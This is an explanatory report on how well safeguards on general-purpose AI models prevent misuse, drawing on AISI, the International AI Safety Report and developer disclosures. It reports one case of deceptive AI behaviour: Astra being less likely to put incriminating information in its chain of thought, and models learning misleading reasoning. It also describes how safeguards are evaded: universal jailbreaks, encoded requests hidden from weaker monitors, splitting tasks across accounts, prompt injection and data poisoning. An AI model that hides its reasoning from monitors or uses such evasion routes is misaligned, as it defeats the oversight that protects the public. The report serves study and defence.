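# Whether current safeguards can reliably prevent harmful outputs from general-purpose AI models

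## What safeguards do AI models have, and what would make them reliable?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, translating, programming or answering scientific questions. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, and most people use it through a chat product or other companies' software. Because its abilities are so broad, it could also help people cause harm. For example, a model that can explain how vaccines work has also learned a good deal about viruses. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help.

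*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery. It also covers cyberattacks and the development of biological and chemical weapons. Developers add child sexual abuse material, violence and self-harm to these harms. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards as covering harmful actions as well as harmful information. Actions matter now that many models work as agents, which use tools and carry out tasks for users.

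Some risks are much easier to spot than others. A person at risk of self-harm may never reveal it in a single message, so the danger shows only across the whole conversation. In biology, legitimate and dangerous work can look almost the same. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

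### One request, layer by layer

Suppose that someone with no laboratory training asks a chatbot for step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus. How the request is handled depends on the product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the Astra model in September, gives enough detail to trace most of that process.

The first layer of safeguards is added during training, before the model receives a user's request. In refusal training, OpenAI trained Astra on real and synthetic requests so that it would decline the dangerous ones. Developers commonly use two techniques for this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers create their own attacks and train the model to handle them properly. The model learns a tendency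 rather than a written rule it must follow, and that tendency can fail on requests unlike those in training. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data.

If refusal training fails and the model would answer the virus request, filters can still block it. A filter, or classifier, is either a separate, usually smaller model or a probe on the main model's internal activity. It checks text and blocks what it scores as harmful. OpenAI passes every Astra conversation through a fast classifier that checks only whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The virus request would trip it on subject matter alone, and the system would then pass the conversation to a slower, more careful check. When a filter fires on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, Anthropic sends the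 request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets a reply but from a model less able to give dangerous help.

More checks run while the model produces its answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors Astra's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it generates text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending words to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends.

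Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer. OpenAI does this for Astra, mainly to detect agents that go beyond what the user asked, for example by moving private data or making destructive changes. That purpose has little to do with the virus request. The monitor runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, but an action may already have done harm by then. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

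The output filter is the last safeguard before a response reaches the user. For Astra, this is the slower check mentioned above, a specially trained model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It checks the response against a taxonomy of threats and blocks anything that counts as high-risk. OpenAI makes the filter stricter than the limits it trains into the model, so the filter also blocks some dual-use help (help that serves both legitimate and harmful work), such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted life-science organisations can apply for access that allows some of this help.

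If a harmful answer gets past these safeguards, OpenAI can still act on the user's account. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can look for patterns in the account's history that no single message would show. OpenAI may then add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or suspend or ban it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company has assessed as higher-risk. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI concedes that account enforcement is coarse and will affect some people doing defensive work.

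Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the filters.

### Jailbreaks, red-teaming and defence in depth

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. People use the word for attacks on different things, which causes confusion. In OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations of Astra itself, it means prompts that get round the model's refusal training when the production filters are switched off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses it for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, including filters. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in OpenAI's evaluations and still be blocked by the filters in the product.

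Jailbreaks also differ in the range of requests they unblock. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests within that margin or slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains one specific kind of dangerous help. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, but definitions vary, so the term is ambiguous unless a definition is named. Anthropic means a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. OpenAI requires the attack to succeed on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the term for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. When the institute times how long its experts take to find one, it also requires the answers to be nearly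 as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, because some jailbreaks make the model worse at the task, and a wrong answer to a dangerous question may be of little use.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Red-teamers often have advantages that outsiders lack. For instance, much of OpenAI's internal team could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal policies behind its safeguards.

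Developers stack safeguards in layers because nobody expects any one layer to stop everything, a strategy called defence in depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces the usual picture of it, a row of Swiss cheese slices in which the solid part of one slice covers a hole in the next. Bengio and colleagues define the strategy as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards. Independence is the most important part of that definition, as the arithmetic below shows.

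### Three meanings of "reliable"

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. Judging this is difficult partly because people use "reliable" for at least three properties, and evidence that a safeguard has one can be nearly worthless for showing that it has another.

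**Seldom failing ordinary users.** In everyday use by people who are not trying to defeat it, a safeguard's reliability depends on how often it lets harmful answers through and how often it blocks legitimate requests (false refusals). Both rates matter, because a model that refused everything would give no harmful answers but would be useless. Even a low rate can mean many failures. If a service received a million plainly worded harmful requests and missed one in 1,000, it would give 1,000 harmful answers.

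**A reliable safeguard holds against an attacker with a stated budget**, which may be a number of attempts, hours of expert work, money, or some combination. Saying that a safeguard "resists attack" without giving a budget leaves out how much effort it can withstand. OpenAI's test against attackers who adjust their approach over several turns sets the budget as a number of attempts, *n*, and Astra counts as having held only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attacks. UK AISI uses the time its experts need to find a working attack, and expects that a novice would need far longer. Makers of safes similarly rate them by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with particular tools.

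The strictest standard is that safeguards **never fail**, meaning that no input gets harmful help out of the model. The developers quoted here do not claim to meet it, and instead describe safeguards that resist attackers with limited resources. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, but says that producing a successful one against its filters takes a great deal of resources. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks, as it defines them, likely exist for any model based on deep learning, and it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

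One published jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but it is almost no evidence of how often ordinary users receive harmful answers. It helps readers assess the risk from determined attackers only if they also know how much effort it took to find and what it got the model to produce.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Take a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts. For a person who asks once, that is a small risk. An attacker can keep asking. The safeguard holds on any one attempt with probability 0.999, so if the attempts are independent it holds on all 1,000 with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

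1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 3,000. To keep the attacker's chance over 1,000 attempts below 5%, the developer would need a failure rate of roughly one in 19,500. A safeguard that works very well in everyday use can therefore still perform poorly against someone who automates repeated attempts over a few hours.

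How much one failure matters depends on the harm. A single image or fraudulent letter may be all that a user wants. OpenAI argues that someone trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one response getting past one layer of safeguards. If the attacker needs ten separate answers and each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of getting all ten within 1,000 attempts is well under one in a million. But the attempts are no longer independent once the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a prompt that works on nearly everything. Each further answer then takes almost no extra effort. This is the main reason evaluators treat universal jailbreaks as the serious case.

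Account bans improve the defender's odds. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is then 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.02), or a little under 5%, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make. An attacker who can keep opening new accounts will still succeed eventually, after about 21 accounts on average. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to return under another name.

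### The arithmetic of overlapping layers

Suppose two layers of safeguards each miss 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses 5% of the requests that get past the first, so together they miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The combined rate is higher if the layers tend to miss the same requests. If the second layer misses half of the requests that get past the first, the pair misses 2.5%. If it misses all of them, the pair misses 5%, the same as the first layer alone.

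If an attacker's attempts are independent, a pair of safeguards with a combined miss rate of 5% gives the attacker an even chance of at least one success after 14 tries. At a miss rate of 0.25%, it takes about 277 tries. That is a real improvement, but over 1,000 tries even the better pair has about a 92% chance of failing at least once.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers, with the stated aim of decorrelating the two. Separate training should help with weaknesses that come from quirks of one training set, but it is less clear that it helps when the weakness lies in what all the layers examine. For example, a user might split a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions. If the model's refusals, the input filter and the output filter each check only one exchange at a time, they may all allow every step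 for the same reason. Reviewing the whole account has a better chance of catching this, unless the user also spreads the steps over several accounts, a case OpenAI includes in its own threat model.

The 5% miss rate also may not hold against an attacker, because it is an average over a particular set of requests and an attacker does not choose at random from that set. Adaptive attackers revise each attempt based on the result of the last, so they move towards requests that all the layers miss. Two layers with nearly independent errors on everyday traffic can therefore fail together on the requests an attacker ends up sending.

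## What do official assessments conclude?

Much of the public evidence on how safeguards hold up against skilled attackers comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has evaluated more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. At first, AISI shared its results mostly with AI companies and within government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, publicly summarized two years of this testing. Ministers and officials will use the report to inform policy and guide work with developers, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

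The other main official source is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), which reviews existing research and does not test models. It can therefore describe how much the wider research supports and where evidence is lacking, beyond what AISI's own attackers managed to do.

### A universal jailbreak in every system

AISI's red-teamers work with developers, posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that break the developers' own policies. They have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested. The jailbreaks worked reliably and reduced the accuracy of the answers only slightly.

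AISI does not say how many of its 30-odd systems went through this test, so "every system" could mean a few or nearly all of them. Even a few would show that leading safeguards can fail against experts. The amount of work the experts had to do varied enormously.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's most striking comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. In each test, an expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model comply with a high share of biological misuse requests, which its developer had trained it to refuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

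In the two tests, the red-teamers exploited an already public weakness in the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one. Part of the 40-fold gap therefore arose because the earlier model's developer had left a known weakness unfixed. If fixing it had raised the time on the earlier model to an hour, the ratio would have been about seven, even though the later model would have been no weaker.

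Two tests are also weak evidence of a trend. AISI does not name the models or say whether one company made both, so the difference could reflect one developer improving or a more careful developer releasing its model later. AISI does think the progress is real and attributes it partly to extra layers of safeguards, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time. It also credits companies' greater efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly.

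A skilled professional could spend seven hours on this in one working day, and because the jailbreak is universal, most of the work is done only once. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, which is important because novices have the most to gain from a model's help with biology. But that estimate assumes the novice has to find the attack alone. If an expert publishes a working jailbreak, anyone can use it until the developer fixes it.

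### Does a compliant answer mean danger?

AISI cautions that a model's compliance in this comparison may not indicate risk, because counting compliant answers does not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A model might agree to help and then give wrong instructions, or give correct ones that only a trained virologist could follow.

Other AISI results partly address accuracy and usefulness to novices. AISI found that its universal jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. In a separate experiment, non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for instance, odds 4.7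 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% in the frontier-model group.

That experiment measured uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a task compared with other available help. It did not test safeguards. Together with the jailbreak results, it suggests that someone who got past the biology safeguards could get practically useful help. AISI also reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation may not mean that using the model more helped them, because more persistent people may both ask more questions and succeed more often.

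The number of hours needed to jailbreak a model measures the strength of its safeguards. Estimating the chance of an attack requires further evidence about who would try, what materials they could obtain and whether anyone would notice.

### Uneven protection

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the seven-hour figure does not describe safeguards in general. AISI found that, even among very recent releases, some systems could be broken with basic, publicly available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort each company put into building and testing defences, and to which systems the company chose to give its most advanced safeguards.

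A model's safeguards can also be strong against one kind of request and weak against another. AISI often found it much easier to get harmful help outside biology. One reason is that a developer may build a monitoring model for only one category of misuse, which leaves the others with fewer layers of protection. Another is that some kinds of harmful request resemble few legitimate ones, so a filter can block them without disrupting much legitimate work. Even within a single category, models answered some malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak. These gaps matter more for everyday reliability than expert attacks do, because exploiting them takes no skill.

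How well safeguards work also depends on how people access the model. Users can run an open-weight model without filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals with basic techniques. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people are running. AISI warns that letting customers further train a model hosted on the company's own servers can also create vulnerabilities that are difficult to close.

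AISI found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, and compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of selected attacks. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for a little under 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 in size).

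This evidence is limited because the competition covered only attacks on agents, and GPQA is only one measure of ability. A weak correlation across companies could also hide a real effect within each company, if some developers of very capable models put little effort into safeguards. Still, the data undercut the hope that models will become robust simply by becoming more capable. AISI also describes a way that greater capability can weaken safeguards. If the main model can interpret a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot, an attacker can use it to hide the content of a conversation from the monitor.

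### The adaptation buffer

AISI accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but considers them worthwhile even if experts can get past every one, because they can delay misuse.

Better algorithms and more efficient computing have quickly made it cheaper to build a model with any given level of ability. When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few expensive models have it. Later, many developers can produce it, and it becomes very hard to make sure that all of them add safeguards. Strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can still delay the point at which malicious users get the ability cheaply. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can practically use it. Governments and companies can use this time to deploy beneficial applications, strengthen rules and prepare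 society for the risk.

This standard is much easier to meet than requiring that a safeguard never fail. A defence that takes an expert seven hours to break fails the stricter test, but it may still stop most would-be misusers for several months.

It is hard to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones. In its Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data to estimate that open-source models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a broad index of benchmarks, and by at most eight on a measure of how long a task models can complete. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. On the newer figures, if a closed model with a new hacking ability came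 out in January, an open-weight model of similar ability would follow between May and August.

That makes the buffer end sooner. Defenders can make it start earlier by spotting a capability before release, since the buffer begins when they first anticipate the problem. But the open-weight lag is only an upper limit on the protection that safeguards provide. If another company releases a closed model with the same ability and weak safeguards, malicious users can use that model without waiting for an open-weight one, and highly skilled attackers may not have to wait for either.

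The buffer also helps only if people use it. Bengio and colleagues discuss measures people could take in that time, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing responses to cyberattacks. They judge current efforts to be uneven and largely untested. I don't think this is a reason to drop safeguards, because dropping them would leave even less time to prepare.

### What the international reviewers say, and how sure they are

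Governments set up the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. A panel of experts nominated by countries gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the governments behind it do not necessarily share its views.

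The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, concludes that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". Developers still cannot fully stop models from doing even well-known and obviously harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. But the report describes content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. It also finds that many leading models now resist most of the older jailbreak methods it lists, although people keep finding new ones.

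An interim paper published three months earlier, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards in more detail. It reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when given 10 attempts. The figure covers prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards, often by planting instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. It comes from results AI developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It is not an estimate of how often someone can get help with a biological weapon.

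If the 10 attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success would mean that each attempt had about a 6.7% chance of success, and 50 attempts would give the attacker about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows why the 50% figure is consistent with AISI's universal jailbreaks, since AISI's experts could keep working until they found one, while the developers' figure covers only 10 attempts.

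AISI found that the effort needed to break some safeguards had risen steeply, while the Key Update reported some evidence that getting round safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. These findings can both be right. AISI's red-teamers attacked finished systems through conversation, whereas the Key Update's main example was data poisoning, which requires a way to get documents into a model's training data. As few as 250 malicious documents can make the model produce undesired outputs when it later receives a specific prompt. A developer that has made its chatbot 40 times harder to jailbreak may have done nothing to protect its training data.

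The judgements on safeguards come without probabilities, so readers have to infer confidence from the wording. The wording is firm that skilled attackers can get past current methods, but much less certain about how well safeguards work in everyday use. The Key Update describes overall effectiveness as uncertain and reports significant disagreement about whether current approaches are sufficient. It attributes this to a lack of shared measures of how safeguards perform in the real world. The 2026 edition adds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose, which makes it harder for outsiders to fill that gap.

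### Official findings from 2026

AISI said in 2025 that it aimed to publish the Trends Report regularly, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 included no second edition. It has instead released findings on separate topics, several of which are relevant to the first edition's conclusions.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This supports the Institute's finding that no system it tested was secure against experts, but it complicates the comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours. Expert time is a good measure of an attack's difficulty when a person has to work it out by hand, but when a program does the searching, the number of queries, the computing bill and the chance of a ban may matter more.

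Another possible safeguard is to remove harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In the Trends Report, AISI thought the early evidence was promising but was unsure how targeted and effective the method would be. In October 2026, it reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools rather than general-purpose chatbots. The effect might not last if someone trained the model further, so tampering with open-weight models remains a concern.

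Models have also become more capable since the Trends Report, which described them as still struggling with realistic cyberattacks that required success at several stages. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. A jailbreak that unlocks hacking help therefore gives an attacker more than it did in 2025, though this does not invalidate the report's safeguards chapter.

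The United Nations' own scientific panel on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, issued its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether by itself or through malicious users. The statement includes no estimate of how likely such harm is and no new measurement of safeguards.

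The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with AISI on a July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The main finding was that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, which is separate from how well its safeguards work. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but is not releasing it publicly. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to interpret official American assessments that use it.

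The EU's General-purpose AI Code of Practice has made testing and reporting formal expectations for developers. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether such frameworks would achieve their safety aims.

### Where officials agree, and what they leave out

AISI and the international reviewers agree that skilled attackers can get past current safeguards, that some defences have improved, and that open-weight models are especially hard to protect. Both favour several layers of defence over one. They differ mostly in emphasis. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says in a single sentence that "huge strides are being made" and that every tested system is open to some form of bypass. Bengio and colleagues, who looked at many more attacks and models, describe progress on worst-case robustness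 as slow. A large gain against biological misuse at a few companies is compatible with slow progress elsewhere.

The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if these bodies had worked independently. AISI staff help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the UN panel. Some of the evidence probably overlaps too. AISI based its comparison of capability and robustness on a competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, which is very likely the same competition that produced the more than 60,000 successful attacks cited in the Key Update.

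The most obvious omission is the names of the models. AISI says it wants to show broad trends, not rank developers. It also withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, since a public list of weak systems with instructions for exploiting them would help attackers. Without the names, people choosing a product cannot tell whether it resembles the 10-minute model or the seven-hour one. AISI adds that it sometimes tests a model before release or with different safeguards from the public version, so even a named model's results might not apply to the version customers use.

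AISI's safeguards chapter also doesn't report how often models refuse legitimate requests. A developer could make a model much harder to jailbreak by making it refuse many legitimate biologists, and a figure for the hours experts need to jailbreak it would show only the improvement. Neither AISI nor Bengio and colleagues specify what level of resistance would be enough.

Private testers have been more willing than AISI to name models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a July test in which the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The results show the same unevenness that AISI had described seven months earlier.

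## How do governments test safeguards?

Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found their universal jailbreaks with help from the companies whose models they were attacking. Much of what outsiders know about that help comes from two posts of 12 September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which describe testing by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, directed readers to those posts, so public details of the tests come largely from the companies tested.

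### The written method

AISI set out how it thinks a safeguard evaluation should go in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which it published in early 2025. The method has five steps:

1. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve, including which harms they should prevent and what kinds of attacker they should withstand.
2. It describes the safeguards it plans to use.
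3. It gathers evidence on whether they are good enough, including from people who try to break them.
4. It plans how to keep checking them after release.
5. It argues in writing that the evidence and the plan are sufficient, or admits that they are not.

A developer that sets its requirement after seeing the test results can choose one that its safeguards already meet. If a company commits in advance to stopping a novice who spends a month trying to get help with a virus, testing can show that it failed. But nobody can say whether the company passed if it only reports afterwards that an expert needed seven hours to bypass the safeguards.

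The method is advice that companies are free to ignore. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute says it wants to improve other organisations' evaluations as well as its own.

A test result alone isn't enough for a company to decide whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* tries to link test results to that decision with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer asks red-teamers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses the estimate to model how much misuse that effort would deter. The second step is much less certain than the first, because red-teamers can measure their own time but not how many would-be attackers would give up after a week.

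### From the agreement to the retest

A government test starts with an agreement because testers need permission as well as access. Companies' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get round their safeguards. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Both companies describe the work as voluntary.

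The two sides then settle which requests the model should refuse. AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards against OpenAI's own definition of biological misuse, and Anthropic gave government testers its list of specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. This avoids arguments about whether an answer was a failure. But a company with a permissive policy faces an easier test, because fewer answers break its rules.

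Tests that use only plainly forbidden requests also miss ambiguous ones, where the same question could come from a chemist or a poisoner. DualChem, an American benchmark released in October 2026, covers these. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI built it with CAISI, which the government had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Experts wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, and Scale put them to about 30 leading models.

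The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that a model can refuse every blatant request in a government test and still judge less clear-cut requests poorly. It doesn't show that the models are dangerous, because many of the questions may deserve an answer and the models were right only about half of the time (about 67% for the best).

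Testers then attack the safeguards. At OpenAI, AISI's team combined specialists in attacking AI models with specialists in biosecurity, and it searched for universal jailbreaks both by hand and with automated tools. Biosecurity specialists are also needed to grade the answers, because someone has to judge whether an answer would really help someone cause harm. Anthropic gave testers versions of its models without safeguards, which made grading more precise because testers could see what the same model was able to say without them.

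Testers send their findings to the company privately. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI made changes, AISI attacked the changed system, and the cycle repeated.

Testers need to retest a fix to find out whether it covers the underlying weakness or only the one prompt in the report. A fix can also become outdated. In an early description of its approach, the AI Security Institute listed the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the outside developments that affect when to test.

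### What the testers found in 2025

CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reports that the classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection, encoded requests and other ways of disguising harmful text. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

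Anthropic patched the prompt-injection weaknesses and made its filters better at detecting disguised content. It restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same kind. It was still using the results of the automated attack to make improvements when it published the post.

AISI tested the biology safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer on the user's behalf. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further. OpenAI also began measuring its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found. Testing the whole product was especially useful because AISI discovered configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without any filter checking it. A test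 of the filter alone would have missed those errors.

OpenAI reported that AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. Neither company published failure rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. AISI's later comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours also suggests that safeguards improved, but it may concern other companies' models.

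CAISI's work with OpenAI examined a different danger, that an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker, but it later found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half of the time.

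OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That speed is encouraging, but the problem came from conventional software flaws with a definite fix. Weaknesses in a trained filter may take much longer to fix, as Anthropic's decision to rebuild part of its defences suggests. The episode also shows that testers who stop early can underestimate a flaw. If CAISI had run out of time after its first analysis, it would have judged the two flaws harmless.

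### Why access matters

Outside testers need only permission to attack the public product. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers much more access, and each kind of access lets testers answer a different question.

| What the tester has | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an attack gets through the whole system |
| Prototype safeguards | Which weaknesses the developer can still fix before release |
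| Filter scores, or the monitor's written reasoning | Whether a change to a failed attack brought it closer to working |
| The ability to switch off single layers | Which layer stopped an attack, and how the others would have done without it |
| A model with no safeguards | What the model can do, and how much of that ability survives a jailbreak |
| Design documents and known weaknesses | Where to look first |

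Testers can find weaknesses in safeguards much faster if they can test each layer separately. Suppose a product has three layers, and any new attack idea has an independent 1 in 100 chance of getting past each one. Testers who see only that the product blocked them would need about a million attempts on average to get past all three, or nearly three years at 1,000 a day. If they could test each layer alone, they would need about 100 attempts to get past each one, or 300 in total, which would take less than a day.

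The testers would then have to combine three partial attacks into one, which might be impossible because a disguise that gets past one layer can trigger another. Even so, the developer would learn within a day that each layer has a weakness, while a tester with access only to the product would probably report after a week that all the safeguards had held.

Seeing a filter's scores helps testers find attacks. If a small change lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.90, they can tell which direction to try next, whereas a refusal alone gives them very little information. Anthropic gave government testers live access to these scores. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and built custom configurations for AISI as the results came in.

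All this access makes the results harder to apply to real attackers. OpenAI points out that malicious users would not have these tools or documents, and that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for them to find. So the hours experts needed with inside help can't be taken as the hours an outsider would need. But there are far more outsiders, they have no deadline, and automated methods can partly make up for missing information. AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for instance, relied only on whether a filter had flagged each request.

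OpenAI also turned off account bans during AISI's tests, so the testers could keep working after they set off flags. OpenAI infers from the large number of flags that its monitoring would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. That seems likely for an attacker with one account, but the tests didn't measure it, and an attacker with many accounts could spread the flags among them. Testers would have to leave bans on to measure how much they slow such an attacker.

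### Who can demand a test?

In the UK, no government body can order a company to hand over a model or fix a weakness. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

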